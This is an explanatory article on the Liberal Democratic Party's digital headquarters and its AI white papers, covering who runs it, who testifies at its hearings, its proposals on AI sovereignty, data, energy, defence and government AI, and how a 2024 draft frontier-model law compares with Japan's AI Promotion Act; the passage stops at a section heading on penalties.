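# The LDP Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society and Japanese AI policy

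## What is the digital headquarters, who runs it and how does it work?

The Headquarters for the Promotion of Digital Society (the digital headquarters) is a policy body of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), Japan's main ruling party. Takuya Hirai, a former digital minister, chairs it, and its members are LDP members of parliament. It issues a recurring package of recommendations to the government, titled Digital Nippon. Since April 2023 a unit inside it has also written the party's white papers on artificial intelligence. That unit began on 3 February 2023 as the Project Team on the Evolution and Implementation of AIs (the AI project team). The AI and web3 Subcommittee, which also deals with blockchain, later took over its work. In October 2026 the digital headquarters began to meet under a new name, the AI and Digital Society Promotion Headquarters.

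### A party body with no powers of its own

The digital headquarters sits under the LDP's Policy Research Council, the organ that examines and approves party policy. Unlike a ministry, it has no legal powers, budget or permanent staff, and it cannot spend public money or issue regulations. All its members belong to the LDP, and it does not vote on bills, which is done by multiparty committees in the Diet, the national parliament.

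The digital headquarters has influence because LDP-led cabinets have, by custom since the 1960s, shown their bills to the party before deciding on them. Officials take a draft to the party group that covers the subject, then to the Policy Research Council, and then to the General Council, the party's standing decision-making organ. The cabinet adopts the bill and sends it to the Diet only after these steps, and the party then expects its members to vote for it. An official who wants a bill passed therefore has good reason to explain it early to the politicians who could hold it up.

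The party also sees government plans before they are final. An annex to the Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026) lists the subcommittee's meetings since October 2025. At the first, on 23 October, the Cabinet Office briefed members on the outline of the AI Basic Plan, the government's programme under the 2025 AI Promotion Act. On 10 December, the Cabinet Office presented a draft. The government completed the plan that month, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity*. The annex gives dates and speakers but no minutes, so it doesn't show whether the members changed anything in the plan.

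Proposals go in the other direction, from party to government, and the first AI white paper shows the steps. The project team held its last hearing on 23 March 2023. The full draft, the LDP's *AI White Paper* (2023), is dated 30 March and stamped "strictly confidential" on the cover. It cannot have stayed confidential for long, since a law firm whose partner had contributed to the draft announced its publication under the same date. The file name of the final summary, the LDP's *AI White Paper (Summary)* (2023), suggests it dates from 13 April.

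The Policy Research Council then approved the paper, and Masaaki Taira, who chaired the team, immediately posted that it was now LDP policy. On 9 May the team handed it to Prime Minister Fumio Kishida at his office, according to a party notice that nishio translated in *AI web3 White Paper*. The council's approval was the most important step, because without it the paper would have been the opinion of some interested members and their advisers.

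The 2026 paper followed the same path. According to Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*, the news agency Kyodo reported on 22 April that the party had a draft and wanted its contents included in the government's summer revision of the AI Basic Plan. The subcommittee met the next day to compile the paper. The Japanese original, the LDP's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), is dated 19 May, and the cabinet adopted the revised plan on 14 July.

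The subcommittee can issue shorter proposals faster. It discussed a draft on the government's AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 17 December 2025 and issued it two days later as the LDP's *Urgent Proposal on Strengthening the Functions of the AI Safety Institute* (2025). The Cabinet Office replied with its *Response to the LDP AI and web3 Subcommittee's Proposal*.

Other LDP bodies use this route too. On 23 October 2026 the party's cybersecurity headquarters, which Taira now heads, took a proposal to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. Akinai (2026) reported in *LDP Cyber Strategy Headquarters Submits Proposal to Prime Minister Takaichi* that the internal affairs minister answered the same day, saying the ministry would respond to the five points addressed to it through a study group and its budget request. The quick answer suggests, but does not prove, that ministry officials had seen the text beforehand.

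The LDP's digital headquarters is easily confused with two government bodies. One is the AI Strategy Headquarters, which draws up the AI Basic Plan. The other is the AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council, which the chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, opened on 22 October 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *AI and Digital Reform Promotion Council* (2026). The digital headquarters had first met under its new, very similar name nine days earlier.

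### Hirai, Taira and Shiozaki

Hirai chaired the party's digital policy committees, the forerunners of the present headquarters, before the government had a digital ministry. In 2020 the pandemic exposed how badly the government's computer systems worked together, when local offices struggled to process online applications for a cash payment to every resident. Yoshihide Suga, who became prime minister that September, promised a single agency to take charge of the government's systems and gave Hirai the job of creating it. The Digital Agency opened on 1 September 2021 with Hirai as its first minister. Hirai left office about a month later, when the prime minister changed, and returned to the party to chair the digital headquarters.

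The politician who built the Digital Agency therefore chairs the party body that questions it. The questions are informed as a result, but the headquarters is not a detached critic of the agency's work.

The My Number card strained that relationship. The card carries each resident's national identity number and also serves as a health insurance card. On 12 May 2023 the health ministry disclosed about 7,300 cases in which insurers had linked a person's number to somebody else's records. Four days later the headquarters published the LDP's *Digital Nippon 2023* (2023), a plan for remaking public administration. Its aims included "push-type" services, which the state provides without waiting for an application. Such services depend on the kind of links that the insurers had got wrong, because an office must know whose record it is reading before it can act without an application.

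At the first meeting under the new name, on 13 October 2026, Hirai called it extremely likely that attackers had used AI in recent cyberattacks. Hirai also spoke about generations, saying that people who use AI as a matter of course sense its risks differently from people who do not, according to *LDP's AI and Digital Society Headquarters Holds First Meeting* (Akinai, 2026), an article based on the party's notice of 15 October.

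Taira led the AI project team from its start and also led a team on web3, the party's term for blockchain-based services. Digitimes reported that the party created the AI team because it feared the government was responding too slowly to ChatGPT. The same article cited the newspaper Nikkan Kogyo Shimbun's view that the lead in AI strategy had moved from the ministries to the politicians.

In the LDP's *AI White Paper 2024* (2024), the team called its first paper the "Big Bang" of Japanese AI. It also wrote that it had recognised the power of generative AI from late autumn 2022, when people first began to talk about ChatGPT. The team did not exist until February 2023, though some of its future members may well have recognised the technology's power in 2022.

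Like Hirai, Taira moved from a party post to the ministry and back, serving as digital minister from October 2024 to October 2025. By October 2026 he was running the party's cybersecurity headquarters. In November the magazine Toyo Keizai published an interview with Taira and claimed in the headline that the government could now work closely with American frontier AI companies in an emergency (Kuramae and Ito (2026), in *Interview with Masaaki Taira, Head of the LDP's Cyber Headquarters*).

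Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer who entered parliament in 2021, was the AI project team's executive director, the member who organises its work and often explains it in public. At a conference in Tokyo in the summer of 2023, Shiozaki presented the party's AI proposals and discussed the idea of a "Japanese ChatGPT". CNET Japan used the phrase "We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore" as the headline of its article, which nishio reposted in translation under the same title. The Yamato was the largest battleship of the Second World War, and aircraft sank it in 1945. For a Japanese audience, it stands for a vast national project that was out of date when it was finished.

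### Who comes to the hearings

Members meet at party headquarters, usually to discuss a single theme, and outside speakers and civil servants brief them and take questions. The AI project team held seven such hearings between 3 February and 23 March 2023 and based its first paper on them. Over the following year it heard from more than 80 experts.

The published list for the third period is detailed enough to count speakers by organisation. It covers 26 meetings between 23 October 2025 and 23 April 2026. Two of these had no outside speaker, and members worked on their own drafts. The table counts each organisation once per meeting and treats Google Japan and Google DeepMind as separate.

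| Affiliation of speakers | Appearances |
|---|---|
| Ministries and other public bodies | 23 |
| Companies | 18 |
| Universities | 4 |
| Associations and consortia | 4 |
| Former senior officials | 2 |
| Law firms | 1 |
| Think tanks | 1 |

Public bodies appear most often, with the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry at five appearances each. Politicians may have taken over the AI policy agenda, but they still get much of their information from the officials whose work they are judging. This does not fit well with the idea that they have taken AI policy away from the ministries.

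Foreign firms or their Japanese arms made seven of the 18 company appearances. Google's companies made three, and Anthropic, TikTok, Palantir and Visa made one each. The Japanese firms ranged from NTT and Honda's research company to start-ups such as Sakana AI.

Civil society groups in the usual sense are nearly absent. The four associations were a crypto-asset trade body, a public-private consortium for women's digital skills, a copyright licensing organisation and a group of associations concerned about AI and voices. The last two brought in people with a grievance, or at least with rights to protect. No trade union, consumer organisation or privacy group appears. When the members discussed work in the age of AI on 15 April 2026, they heard from the labour ministry and an economist from the University of Tokyo.

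The count measures only invitations, which are not the same as influence. A ministry that reads out a prepared briefing counts the same as a chief executive who gets an hour with the members. Private meetings and written submissions are not included. Some of the sessions were about stablecoins and crypto-asset taxation, which raises the totals for finance. A union could also have reached the same politicians through another party body, such as the one that deals with labour. Still, a member who relied on these meetings alone would have heard a lot about how to spread AI and rather little from the people it will be used on.

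### Visits from the AI companies

The best-known visitor was Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who met Kishida on 10 April 2023, in the project team's third month. Altman said afterwards that OpenAI was considering an office in Japan, according to *Japan govt eyes AI adoption as OpenAI CEO visits PM Kishida* (Komiya and Sugiyama, 2023). The two men discussed the technology's benefits and risks, including privacy and copyright infringement. The government's spokesman, Hirokazu Matsuno, said that Japan would look at using tools such as ChatGPT. The reception was friendly for the time. Less than two weeks earlier, Italy's privacy regulator had ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data.

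Altman also met the LDP's AI project team that day and brought seven offers. OpenAI would

- give Japanese material more weight in its training data;
- help to analyse the government's public data;
- share know-how on using language models and on their pitfalls;
- provide new functions early, such as GPT-4's ability to read images;
- look into ways of keeping sensitive data inside Japan;
- strengthen its presence in the country;
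- train young researchers and students.

Most of these promises would also have helped OpenAI win Japanese customers, and the company set no date or amount for any of them. The promise of a stronger presence is the easiest to check, because OpenAI opened a Tokyo office in April 2024.

The team's confidential draft, which called for a new national AI strategy, was already eleven days old when Altman arrived. This suggests that his visit was not the source of the party's enthusiasm.

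Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke to the members on 29 October 2025. The agenda covered both the company's "vision for responsible AI" and its market strategy in Japan. Amodei was in Tokyo to open Anthropic's first office in the Asia-Pacific region and also met Takaichi. In the same week the company signed a memorandum of cooperation with AISI, as Akinai recounts.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, spoke at a hearing on 17 March 2026 about artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The subcommittee drew on the hearing in the opening chapter of the white paper, where it introduces Legg as the person who coined the term and quotes Legg's remark that agentic AI is "only the beginning of an enormous transformation".

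Jack Clark, another founder of Anthropic, was the guest at the renamed headquarters' first meeting on 13 October 2026. It was his first trip to Japan, according to DeveloperZine's *One Year of Anthropic Japan*. Clark described how attackers use AI and how the technology might develop, with examples that the party did not disclose in its notice. Members then asked for closer ties between Anthropic, AISI and the National Cybersecurity Office, the cabinet's coordinating body for cyber defence. Asking a company to help protect the country against misuse of the kind of product it sells is sensible enough, since the company sees the misuse first, but it also makes the government more dependent on what the company chooses to share.

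### The outside drafters

The project team and its successor have relied on working groups of outside experts, many of them lawyers in private practice, to help write their papers on AI. One member in 2023 was Hiroyuki Sanbe, a partner at the law firm Atsumi & Sakai, which announced that the first white paper included recommendations from his working group (Sanbe (2023), in *AI White Paper*). Working group members also drafted the outline of a basic law on AI that the team took up in early 2024.

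The subcommittee named seven people in its 2026 working group. Four are lawyers. Atsushi Okada is at Mori Hamada & Matsumoto, Ryo Matsukura runs the AI company AVILEN, and Keiji Tonomura and Togo Kitajima are at Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, where Shiozaki was a partner before entering politics. The other three are Naoto Ikegai, a law and policy scholar at Hitotsubashi University; Kota Umeda, a think-tank researcher; and Hisashi Asanuma, formerly the top official of the Digital Agency.

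Lawyers are an obvious choice for a party that wants proposals ministries can turn into rules, and these lawyers know the technology. But large commercial law firms also advise the companies that will have to follow the rules. The published list gives the members' employers but not their clients, so an outsider cannot tell whether a particular recommendation would help a member's client.

Several of the party's advisers also advise the government. Two days after Kishida received the first white paper, the government's AI Strategy Council first met. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo chaired the meeting, and the members included Okada and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the First AI Strategy Council* (2023). Matsuo and Kitano were two of the three experts the project team had quoted at the start of its paper.

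The overlap was larger three years later. Matsuo again chaired the government's expert panel on AI strategy when it met on 9 April 2026, two weeks before the subcommittee compiled its new paper. Okada and Ikegai, both from the party's working group, attended as members. So did Ren Ito of Sakana AI and Akiko Murakami, the director of AISI, who had each spoken at a party hearing in the preceding months (Cabinet Office, *Minutes of the Fourth Expert Panel on AI Strategy*, 2026). An idea that appears first in a party paper and later in a government plan may therefore have come from one person who advised on both.

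## What has it asked the government to do to develop and use AI?

The digital headquarters makes its requests to the government in two series of papers. The older series, Digital Nippon, covers digital policy as a whole, from cloud computing for ministries to online applications. The party started it in 2010, while in opposition, and had issued it every year up to 2023, according to the LDP's summary of *Digital Nippon 2023* (2023). The headquarters also credits the series there with Japan's basic laws on cybersecurity and on public and private data, and with the creation of the Digital Agency. The second series, the AI white papers, came out in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026.

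Each Digital Nippon has a theme. In 2023 it was public administration in a shrinking country, which the state would have to run well without extra staff or money. That year's package included a "digital marketplace", an online catalogue from which public offices could buy software. The 2024 theme was data. On 20 May 2025 members delivered the next edition to Taira, who by then was digital minister. They asked the government to restart digital policy and return to the Digital Agency's founding ideas, according to the agency's *We received a proposal on "Digital Nippon 2025"* (2025). Taira was unlikely to be hostile to the proposal because it came from former colleagues.

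The 2025 AI white paper called for a new national strategy and for one body to coordinate AI policy across the ministries, according to the subcommittee's *AI White Paper 2.0*. In 2026 the members made a more detailed request for coordination. They asked for a task force in the Cabinet Secretariat under the minister for AI, a fund for the task force to draw on, and more than twice as many staff in the Cabinet Office's AI policy office.

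### From Japanese models to "AI Sovereignty"

In 2023 the best language models were American, and experts doubted that Japan could soon compete alone. The AI project team therefore advised companies and ministries to build on foreign foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. It also advised the government to invest in domestic capacity at the same time. This gave Japan useful services straight away and some protection if it later lost access to foreign models.

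The subcommittee still wanted both in 2026, but now called the combination "AI Sovereignty". Its paper that year defines this as neither complete self-sufficiency nor full dependence on others. The term applies to the whole "AI stack", from chips, computing power and data to models, applications and daily operations. The subcommittee rejected "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism", the idea that Japan should produce every part of its AI systems itself.

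The subcommittee wanted Japan to be able to keep systems running in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research if a supplier fails or withdraws, and to replace that supplier. Private companies and general users could use the best technology from anywhere. The subcommittee also wanted buyers, including ministries, to be able to compare what different models maximise and which values they prioritise, as well as their speed and price.

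The definition rules out "excessive dependence" on any one country or company but does not say how much is excessive, so a minister could defend almost any mixture of Japanese and foreign technology as sovereign. It is more useful for assessing each system separately, by asking whether the office that runs it could switch suppliers and how long that would take.

The members also asked the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) to develop a shared Japanese foundation model that handles several kinds of data, for use in robots and other machines. METI already had ¥387.3 billion for the project in the 2026 fiscal year. By 2027 the ministry was to have a base for AI agents that matched the top models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking by an independent testing firm. By 2029 the base was to carry out real tasks, including specialised professional work.

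This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 doubts about competing alone. Japan would have to catch up with the leading models of 2027, which will be better than those of 2026. The case for a robotics model is stronger, because Japanese manufacturers have machines and production data that chatbot developers lack. But meeting the index target would also require strength in general-purpose AI.

The subcommittee also wanted other countries to need Japan, which it called "strategic indispensability". Japanese firms hold 78% of the world market for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that chipmakers use to print circuits, 53% for silicon wafers, and 28% for chipmaking equipment, where Japan is second to the United States. A government that depends on these supplies has a reason not to cut Japan off from its country's technology. The subcommittee acknowledged that Japan's equipment shares were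 tending to fall. It backed existing targets for domestic semiconductor sales of ¥15 trillion by 2030 and ¥40 trillion by 2040, and asked METI to build publicly financed centres where companies could design their own chips.

### Specialist AI, robots and cars

Much of the 2026 programme is based on the idea that Japan can win with "vertical AI", systems built for one field such as drug discovery or elderly care, and "physical AI", which controls machines. Skilled workers in factories, hospitals and care homes have knowledge that isn't on the internet. If Japanese companies turn this knowledge into data, they can train systems that foreign developers cannot easily copy. The subcommittee cited an estimate that the Japanese market for vertical AI would reach about ¥3 trillion by 2030.

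The members themselves raised the main objection, that general-purpose models may eventually replace specialist ones, and concluded that Japan must move fast. Moving fast does not really answer the objection, since a general model could replace an early specialist model as well as a late one. The data might keep its value, though, because the general model would need it too.

The software that collects and organises a company's data is therefore important. A few foreign firms dominate the market, and the members wanted METI to pay for Japanese alternatives. They proposed larger grants over longer periods through GENIAC, the ministry's support programme for generative AI developers, and then help finding customers, including public offices.

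The obstacle for robots is that each company keeps its own records in its own format. The subcommittee proposed "data factories", where test robots would produce training data on a large scale. It also asked METI to set up an expert panel to consider who pays when a robot causes an accident and whether owners should have to register robots.

Cars are the most urgent case in the paper. Older self-driving systems divide the work into modules and follow written rules. In newer "end-to-end" systems, one AI model learns to turn camera images directly into steering and braking, and improves with more driving data. Japanese developers were still mostly using the older approach, while the British firm Wayve expected to have its system in Japanese manufacturers' cars in the 2027 fiscal year. Every kilometre driven with a foreign system would widen the gap. The members therefore wanted METI to help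 pay for computing power and to build a pool of driving data that rival carmakers could share. They also wanted subsidies for buyers of autonomous vehicles. The plan's weak point is that carmakers may not want to share their driving data, since the paper says this data will decide the competition.

AI use was low outside large companies. Under 10% of firms with fewer than 100 employees used it, and Japanese schools ranked 54th of 55 in an OECD comparison. The headquarters proposed modest remedies: seminars for business owners in every prefecture, help with investment costs, and training for 3,000 teachers in the summer of 2026.

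### One trillion yen and 3,000 researchers

The best-known figure in the 2026 programme is the ¥1 trillion over five years that the subcommittee asked the government to spend specifically on AI for science. The money would fund agents and automated research systems that can search the literature, suggest hypotheses, plan experiments and analyse the results. The Asia Business Daily headline said the LDP was investing the money, but the subcommittee was requesting it from the government.

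Spread evenly, this comes to ¥200 billion a year, about half of METI's 2026 budget for the robotics model. The members justified the request by saying that Japan has good research data and facilities but comparatively weak computing resources and funding. They did not break the sum down by year or programme.

The education ministry was to train at least 3,000 advanced AI researchers in the same five years, and to support 3,000 AI-driven research projects in three years, 1,000 of them in the first. The paper gives no calculation for these targets or for its target of 3,000 for teachers. The subcommittee did not define an "advanced" researcher, which leaves the ministry much freedom to decide whether it has met the researcher target. The accompanying proposals are more specific and include better pay and stable careers for the engineers and technical staff who keep research computers running,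 and access to computing power for young researchers and small laboratories.

### Data for training AI

The LDP's *Digital Nippon 2024*, dated 21 May 2024, is about data strategy. It covers the period when Japan had no such strategy, the government's adoption of the first comprehensive one in 2021, and what changed afterwards. It also discusses "digital public goods", shared components that many organisations can reuse instead of each paying for its own, such as an app that confirms a user's identity or a platform for exchanging data.

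AI developers need large amounts of data in consistent formats, with permission to use it. In its 2025 summary, *Digital Administrative and Fiscal Reform 2025*, the government took up both issues and announced work on new data legislation for the next ordinary session of the Diet. The summary covered common standards, trustworthy exchange platforms and a central office for data strategy.

The summary also promised an early bill to amend the personal information law. Companies in Japan generally need a person's consent before they pass their data to others. The government planned to reconsider how far individuals should be involved when companies use data to produce statistics, which it said included AI development. In return, it planned rules to ensure compliance after the fact. People would probably have less say before a company used their data, and the authorities would have more power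 to act against misuse.

When the LDP published its 2026 paper, the amendment was before the Diet. So was a separate bill to open more of the state's data. The subcommittee's proposals were mostly about making full use of both once they passed:

- The Digital Agency would write guidelines for priority fields, so that companies could train AI on data from national ministries and agencies.
- The Cabinet Office would review the rules in each industry and remove obstacles to collecting and combining private data.
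- The education ministry would decide which research data to share and which to protect, and when researchers could send data abroad or use it to train large models.

The members described the personal information law mainly as an obstacle. In the chapter on robots, they listed it with the trade secret rules among the things that make data hard to use. They did want some safeguards, such as cloud services for researchers that do not train on the researchers' data. The paper says little about what the new rules would still forbid, which is the important question for a patient or customer whose records end up in a training set.

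### Electricity and data centres

Data centres and the semiconductor plants that Japan is subsidising both need a lot of electricity. The ministries had been planning AI, energy and regional development separately. The subcommittee asked them to plan the three together, mainly through METI and the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

| Problem | Proposal |
|---|---|
| AI may use more power than official forecasts assume | METI regularly revises the demand scenarios behind the national energy plan and combines nuclear, thermal and renewable power |
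| Data centres crowd into the big cities | The two ministries plan power and communications lines together and steer investors to suitable sites in several regions |
| Power is limited | METI supports energy-saving technology, including chips and servers that send data by light instead of electrical wiring |
| Japan may lose access to foreign equipment or software | METI looks for weak points, finds more suppliers in friendly countries and supports server production in Japan |
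| The fastest growth is overseas | METI helps Japanese suppliers of power and cooling equipment to sell abroad, especially in the United States, the Middle East and Asia |

The members gave priority to domestic data centres for public administration, critical infrastructure, sensitive data and systems that must respond instantly, and accepted foreign ones for much of the rest. This distinction is the paper's clearest practical use of "AI Sovereignty", because an official could apply it to a given system.

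In the chapter, the members predicted an "explosive" rise in demand for electricity but gave no figure. They also did not say how much new generating capacity Japan should build or who should pay for the new power lines. They wanted investors to win the understanding of local residents but proposed no procedure for doing so.

### Defence

The subcommittee wanted the Ministry of Defense to move to "AI and Data Centric Warfare", in which AI would connect intelligence, command, supply and maintenance instead of serving as a separate tool in each. It asked the ministry to include this in its AI policy, and the government to include it in the planned revision of the country's three main defence documents. The Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, are short of personnel, and the United States is introducing AI throughout its armed forces. The subcommittee feared that without this change, Japan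 would make decisions more slowly than an opponent and find it harder to operate alongside the United States.

The other requests address practical obstacles. Because the services keep their data separately, the headquarters asks the ministry to consider naming one unit with the authority to combine them. Military procurement assumes a finished product, but developers update AI models continually, so the headquarters asks the ministry to buy faster and allow for updates in its contracts. It also asks for changes to training for everyone from front-line units to staff officers, because officers need to know what AI can do before they can plan with it.

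Cooperation with the United States is a harder problem. The members wrote that some command systems should connect to allied software, but that Japan must control the parts that store sensitive data and decide who may see it. Japan could then use American software without handing over its secrets, but it would still depend on the supplier for the software's analysis, which may be the part a commander relies on most.

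The subcommittee did not include funding amounts or deadlines in these defence proposals. The chapter also does not cover which decisions a human must make before the military uses force, which is surprising because the paper's second main theme is what only humans can do.

### From parliamentary answers to Gennai

In 2023 the AI project team called for pilot projects in the ministries, including one that would use AI to help draft ministers' answers to parliamentary questions. Officials often work late on these answers because the questions arrive shortly before the debate. This was also a sensible place to begin because an official checks each draft before anybody relies on it.

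By 13 June 2025 the cabinet had adopted a digital priority plan that provided for chief AI officers, an advisory board on advanced uses, and a shared AI service for the whole government, provisionally named "Government AI". The Digital Agency's service is now called Gennai, a pun on "gen AI" and the name of Hiraga Gennai, an eighteenth-century inventor. Officials can chat with it, get help with writing and use applications made for administrative work.

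In May 2026 the subcommittee expected the agency to make Gennai available to about 180,000 employees across all ministries and agencies by the end of September. The members called it one of the largest government AI systems in the world. That may be true when measured by how many people can use it, but the figure does not show how many do or how often.

The members wanted Gennai to run AI agents before the end of the year. They also wanted officials to be able to build small applications by describing them in ordinary language, and then share them with other ministries. Local governments would get the software as open source, with the first adoption in the 2026 fiscal year. The members also presented Gennai as a working example of "AI Sovereignty", since its design should let the government change models without replacing the whole service.

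Gennai helps officials do their existing work, but the subcommittee's larger idea, "Government AX" (AI transformation), is to change the work itself. Most administrative law assumes that a person fills in an application, another person examines it and somebody is responsible for the decision. If a resident's AI agent applies for a benefit and a ministry's agent checks the claim, the law has to specify how the first agent proves whom it represents and who is responsible for a mistake by either agent.

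The members asked the Digital Agency to set up a commission to review laws and guidelines across the ministries with such cases in mind. The commission would decide which steps officials could automate, set rules for different levels of AI autonomy, work out how people could obtain redress, and put laws into a form that computers can read. Ministries and companies would test new procedures in a "Japan AX Sandbox", and the commission would use the results.

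A public dashboard would track progress. The subcommittee suggested measuring how much faster offices process cases and how many fewer they send back. Both measures are useful, but an agent that quickly and wrongly refused claims could do well on them. Counting decisions that officials later reversed would help to catch this.

### Web3 and money for AI agents

Taira's web3 project team delivered its own white paper to Kishida on the same day as the AI team, according to nishio. The paper was about blockchains, which are shared digital ledgers that no single company controls. The team wanted a minister for web3, visas for skilled crypto workers, and clearer rules on non-fungible tokens (NFTs), blockchain records that people trade as proof of ownership of digital items, according to Cryptonewz (2023). The NFT market had collapsed by the time of the next web3 white paper, so some of its natural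 audience had probably already lost interest, but the headquarters still included it in Digital Nippon 2024.

By 2026, AI agents had given the AI and web3 Subcommittee a new reason to be interested in blockchains. The agents were starting to search for products, compare them and pay on a customer's behalf. They may make many small payments at any hour, and the members thought existing payment systems might not be able to handle them. Stablecoins, digital tokens whose value follows an ordinary currency, are one alternative. The subcommittee worried that Japan would end up using foreign payment systems and tokens tied to foreign currencies, and so lose some control over its own money.

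The headquarters asked the Financial Services Agency to coordinate with the Bank of Japan on a plan for finance in the age of AI agents, and to test whether payment systems could handle the traffic from agents. It also asked the government to settle the legal position of agents. Under current law only people and organisations can enter into transactions, so it is unclear who must pay when an agent spends more than its owner allowed. CoinGeek reported that the LDP had officially approved a proposal on AI and blockchain finance and would work with government agencies to turn it into policy.

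The legal question needs an answer whichever payment system agents end up using. The argument for stablecoins is weaker, since card companies also want agents to pay through their networks. The subcommittee heard from JPYC, which issues a yen stablecoin, in November 2025 and from the group president of Visa in April 2026.

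## What rules for AI has it proposed, and what became law?

Until 2025 Japan had no general law on AI. It relied on soft law (guidelines and standards that do not bind companies) and on older laws for particular fields such as medicine and transport. In the March 2023 draft of its first white paper, the AI project team traced this policy back to 2019 and argued that the policy's risks would eventually outweigh its benefits. Europe, the United States and China were discussing or enforcing binding rules (hard law). AI services cross borders and the leading models were mostly Western, so Japan's AI market could become isolated if its rules differed too much from those of other countries.

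The team named three areas in which it wanted the government to study countermeasures, including legislation:

- **Serious human rights violations**, such as the use of AI to exploit children or to watch citizens as authoritarian states do.
- **National security**, including cyberattacks, military uses and AI products that spy on their users.
- **Interference in democratic processes**, such as foreign meddling in elections, deepfakes of politicians and floods of AI-written comments on bills.

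The team did not yet propose a law. It thought legislation alone could not keep up with the technology, and it asked for faster exemptions for companies that existing rules held back.

The isolation argument has weakened because it assumed that Europe and the United States were moving closer together. In January 2025 the new American administration revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, and in July 2026 the European Union postponed its main duties for high-risk systems (Saito, Namba and Sano of the One Asia Lawyers group, *Japan's AI Legislation*, 2026). The party's later papers rely more on the argument that Japan needs legal powers to find out what is happening in an emergency.

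### The 2024 draft

Five members of the team's working group made that argument in February 2024. Keiji Tonomura, Atsushi Okada, Naoto Ikegai and colleagues (2024), four lawyers and a law professor, set out a "Responsible AI Promotion Basic Act" in *Draft Concept for Legal Governance to Promote Responsible AI*. Its binding part covered only developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful ones, and would have worked in five steps:

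1. The state designates developers whose foundation models exceed a certain scale or serve certain purposes.
2. These developers set up internal systems to meet seven duties.
3. Companies or industry associations write the detailed standards.
4. The developers report regularly to the state or to a body such as AISI. The state reviews the reports, publishes its findings and can demand corrections. After a breach or an incident, it can also demand information and inspect premises.
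5. Developers that break the reporting duty or disobey an order face fines or criminal penalties.

The seven duties were to test models in high-risk areas, both internally and with outsiders; share information about risks with the government and other companies; protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model; help outsiders find and report weaknesses; tell users when content is AI-generated; publish what a model can and cannot do; and promote research on AI's social risks. The duties came from eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made to the American government. The only one left out was the eighth, a promise to develop AI that helps with society's greatest problems. Large developers would have found it awkward to call the duties unreasonable, since many had already promised to carry them out.

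The draft left open whether to measure scale by the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) or by something else, whether companies would have to register first, how far the law would reach abroad, and how large the fines would be. It was not meant to cover small models or start-ups, according to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft* (2024), which calls the text a private proposal.

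The draft was never a bill, and its text was never party policy. But in *Japan's ruling party pushes for AI legislation within 2024, Nikkei reports*, Reuters relayed that the LDP wanted a law that year, with penal rules for developers such as OpenAI. That April, the project team annexed the draft's outline to *AI White Paper 2024*. The paper asked the government to draw on the draft's thinking and create a "minimum necessary" legal framework for models with extremely large risks, while keeping voluntary risk management as the basis of Japanese policy. The team thus endorsed binding duties for a few developers but left the government to choose the developers and define the duties.

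### What the AI Promotion Act kept

The government gave the question to an expert panel, the AI Institutional Study Group. Tonomura, Okada and Ikegai attended its fourth meeting, according to the study group's minutes (2024). The panel reported in February 2025, and the Diet passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May. The Act took full effect on 1 September.

| | 2024 draft | AI Promotion Act |
|---|---|---|
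| Companies covered | Designated developers of frontier models | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI |
| Main duties | Seven safety and transparency duties | Try to use AI actively; cooperate with government measures |
| Detailed standards | Industry writes them to fulfil legal duties | The state issues non-binding guidelines |
| Regular safety reports | Required | Not required |
| Powers after an incident | Demand information, inspect premises, order corrections | Investigate, guide and advise |
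| Penalties | Fines or criminal penalties, amounts undecided | None |
| Support for AI research and use | Included | The main purpose of the Act |

The AI and web3 Subcommittee's *AI White Paper 2.0* describes the draft as the foundation of the Act. The Act kept the draft's support for AI and its idea that the state should look into risks, but dropped the binding part, which had made the draft controversial.

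The study group's *Interim Report* (2025) started from the premises that Japan was behind other countries in developing and using AI and that many people were worried about the technology. The group wanted to combine guidelines with existing laws to promote innovation and deal with risks at the same time. Japan already had laws on privacy, copyright and trade secrets, and sector laws could cover essential services. The group also wanted the government to keep studying legislation for future risks.

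Existing law handles many complaints about AI well, but it handles the problem the draft addressed less well. Privacy and copyright laws each deal with a particular kind of harm, and they do not generally give officials the right to see a developer's safety tests before anything goes wrong.

Public opinion also does not explain why the law regulates very little. To support the bill, the Cabinet Office's outline cited a survey by the accounting firm KPMG in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, more than in the United States, Germany or China. Only 13% thought current rules made AI safe to use.

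### Articles 13 and 16

Article 13 requires the state to issue guidelines in line with international norms, and the government adopted them in December 2025. The non-binding guidelines recommend that companies involve senior managers in overseeing AI, explain where training data came from, develop ways of marking AI-generated content and prepare for breakdowns.

Under Article 16, the state is to collect information, analyse cases in which improper uses of AI have violated people's rights, and give guidance and advice. Saito and colleagues point out that this wording directs the state to act rather than merely permitting it to. Article 7 requires companies to cooperate, but there is no penalty for refusing. Press reports have suggested that the government might publicly name companies in some cases. The responsible minister told the Diet that the Act also covers foreign companies doing business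 with people in Japan.

For example, suppose Japanese power companies use a model from a large American developer, and engineers discover that certain inputs make it shut down equipment. Officials ask the developer what causes the fault and which other systems it affects, but the developer is busy answering regulators at home and refuses to explain. Tonomura and colleagues described a similar case, in which Western authorities received detailed information while Japan waited.

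Under the 2024 draft, the developer would probably have been on the state's list. Officials would have had its earlier reports and could have demanded an explanation and inspected its premises. If it still refused, they could have imposed penalties. An inspection in Tokyo might have achieved little if the engineers and records were in California.

Under the Act, the Cabinet Office can investigate, remind the developer of its duty to cooperate, advise the power companies and warn the public, but it cannot force the developer to answer. The developer may well answer to protect its reputation, but a company with few Japanese customers has less reason to.

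### The return of penalties

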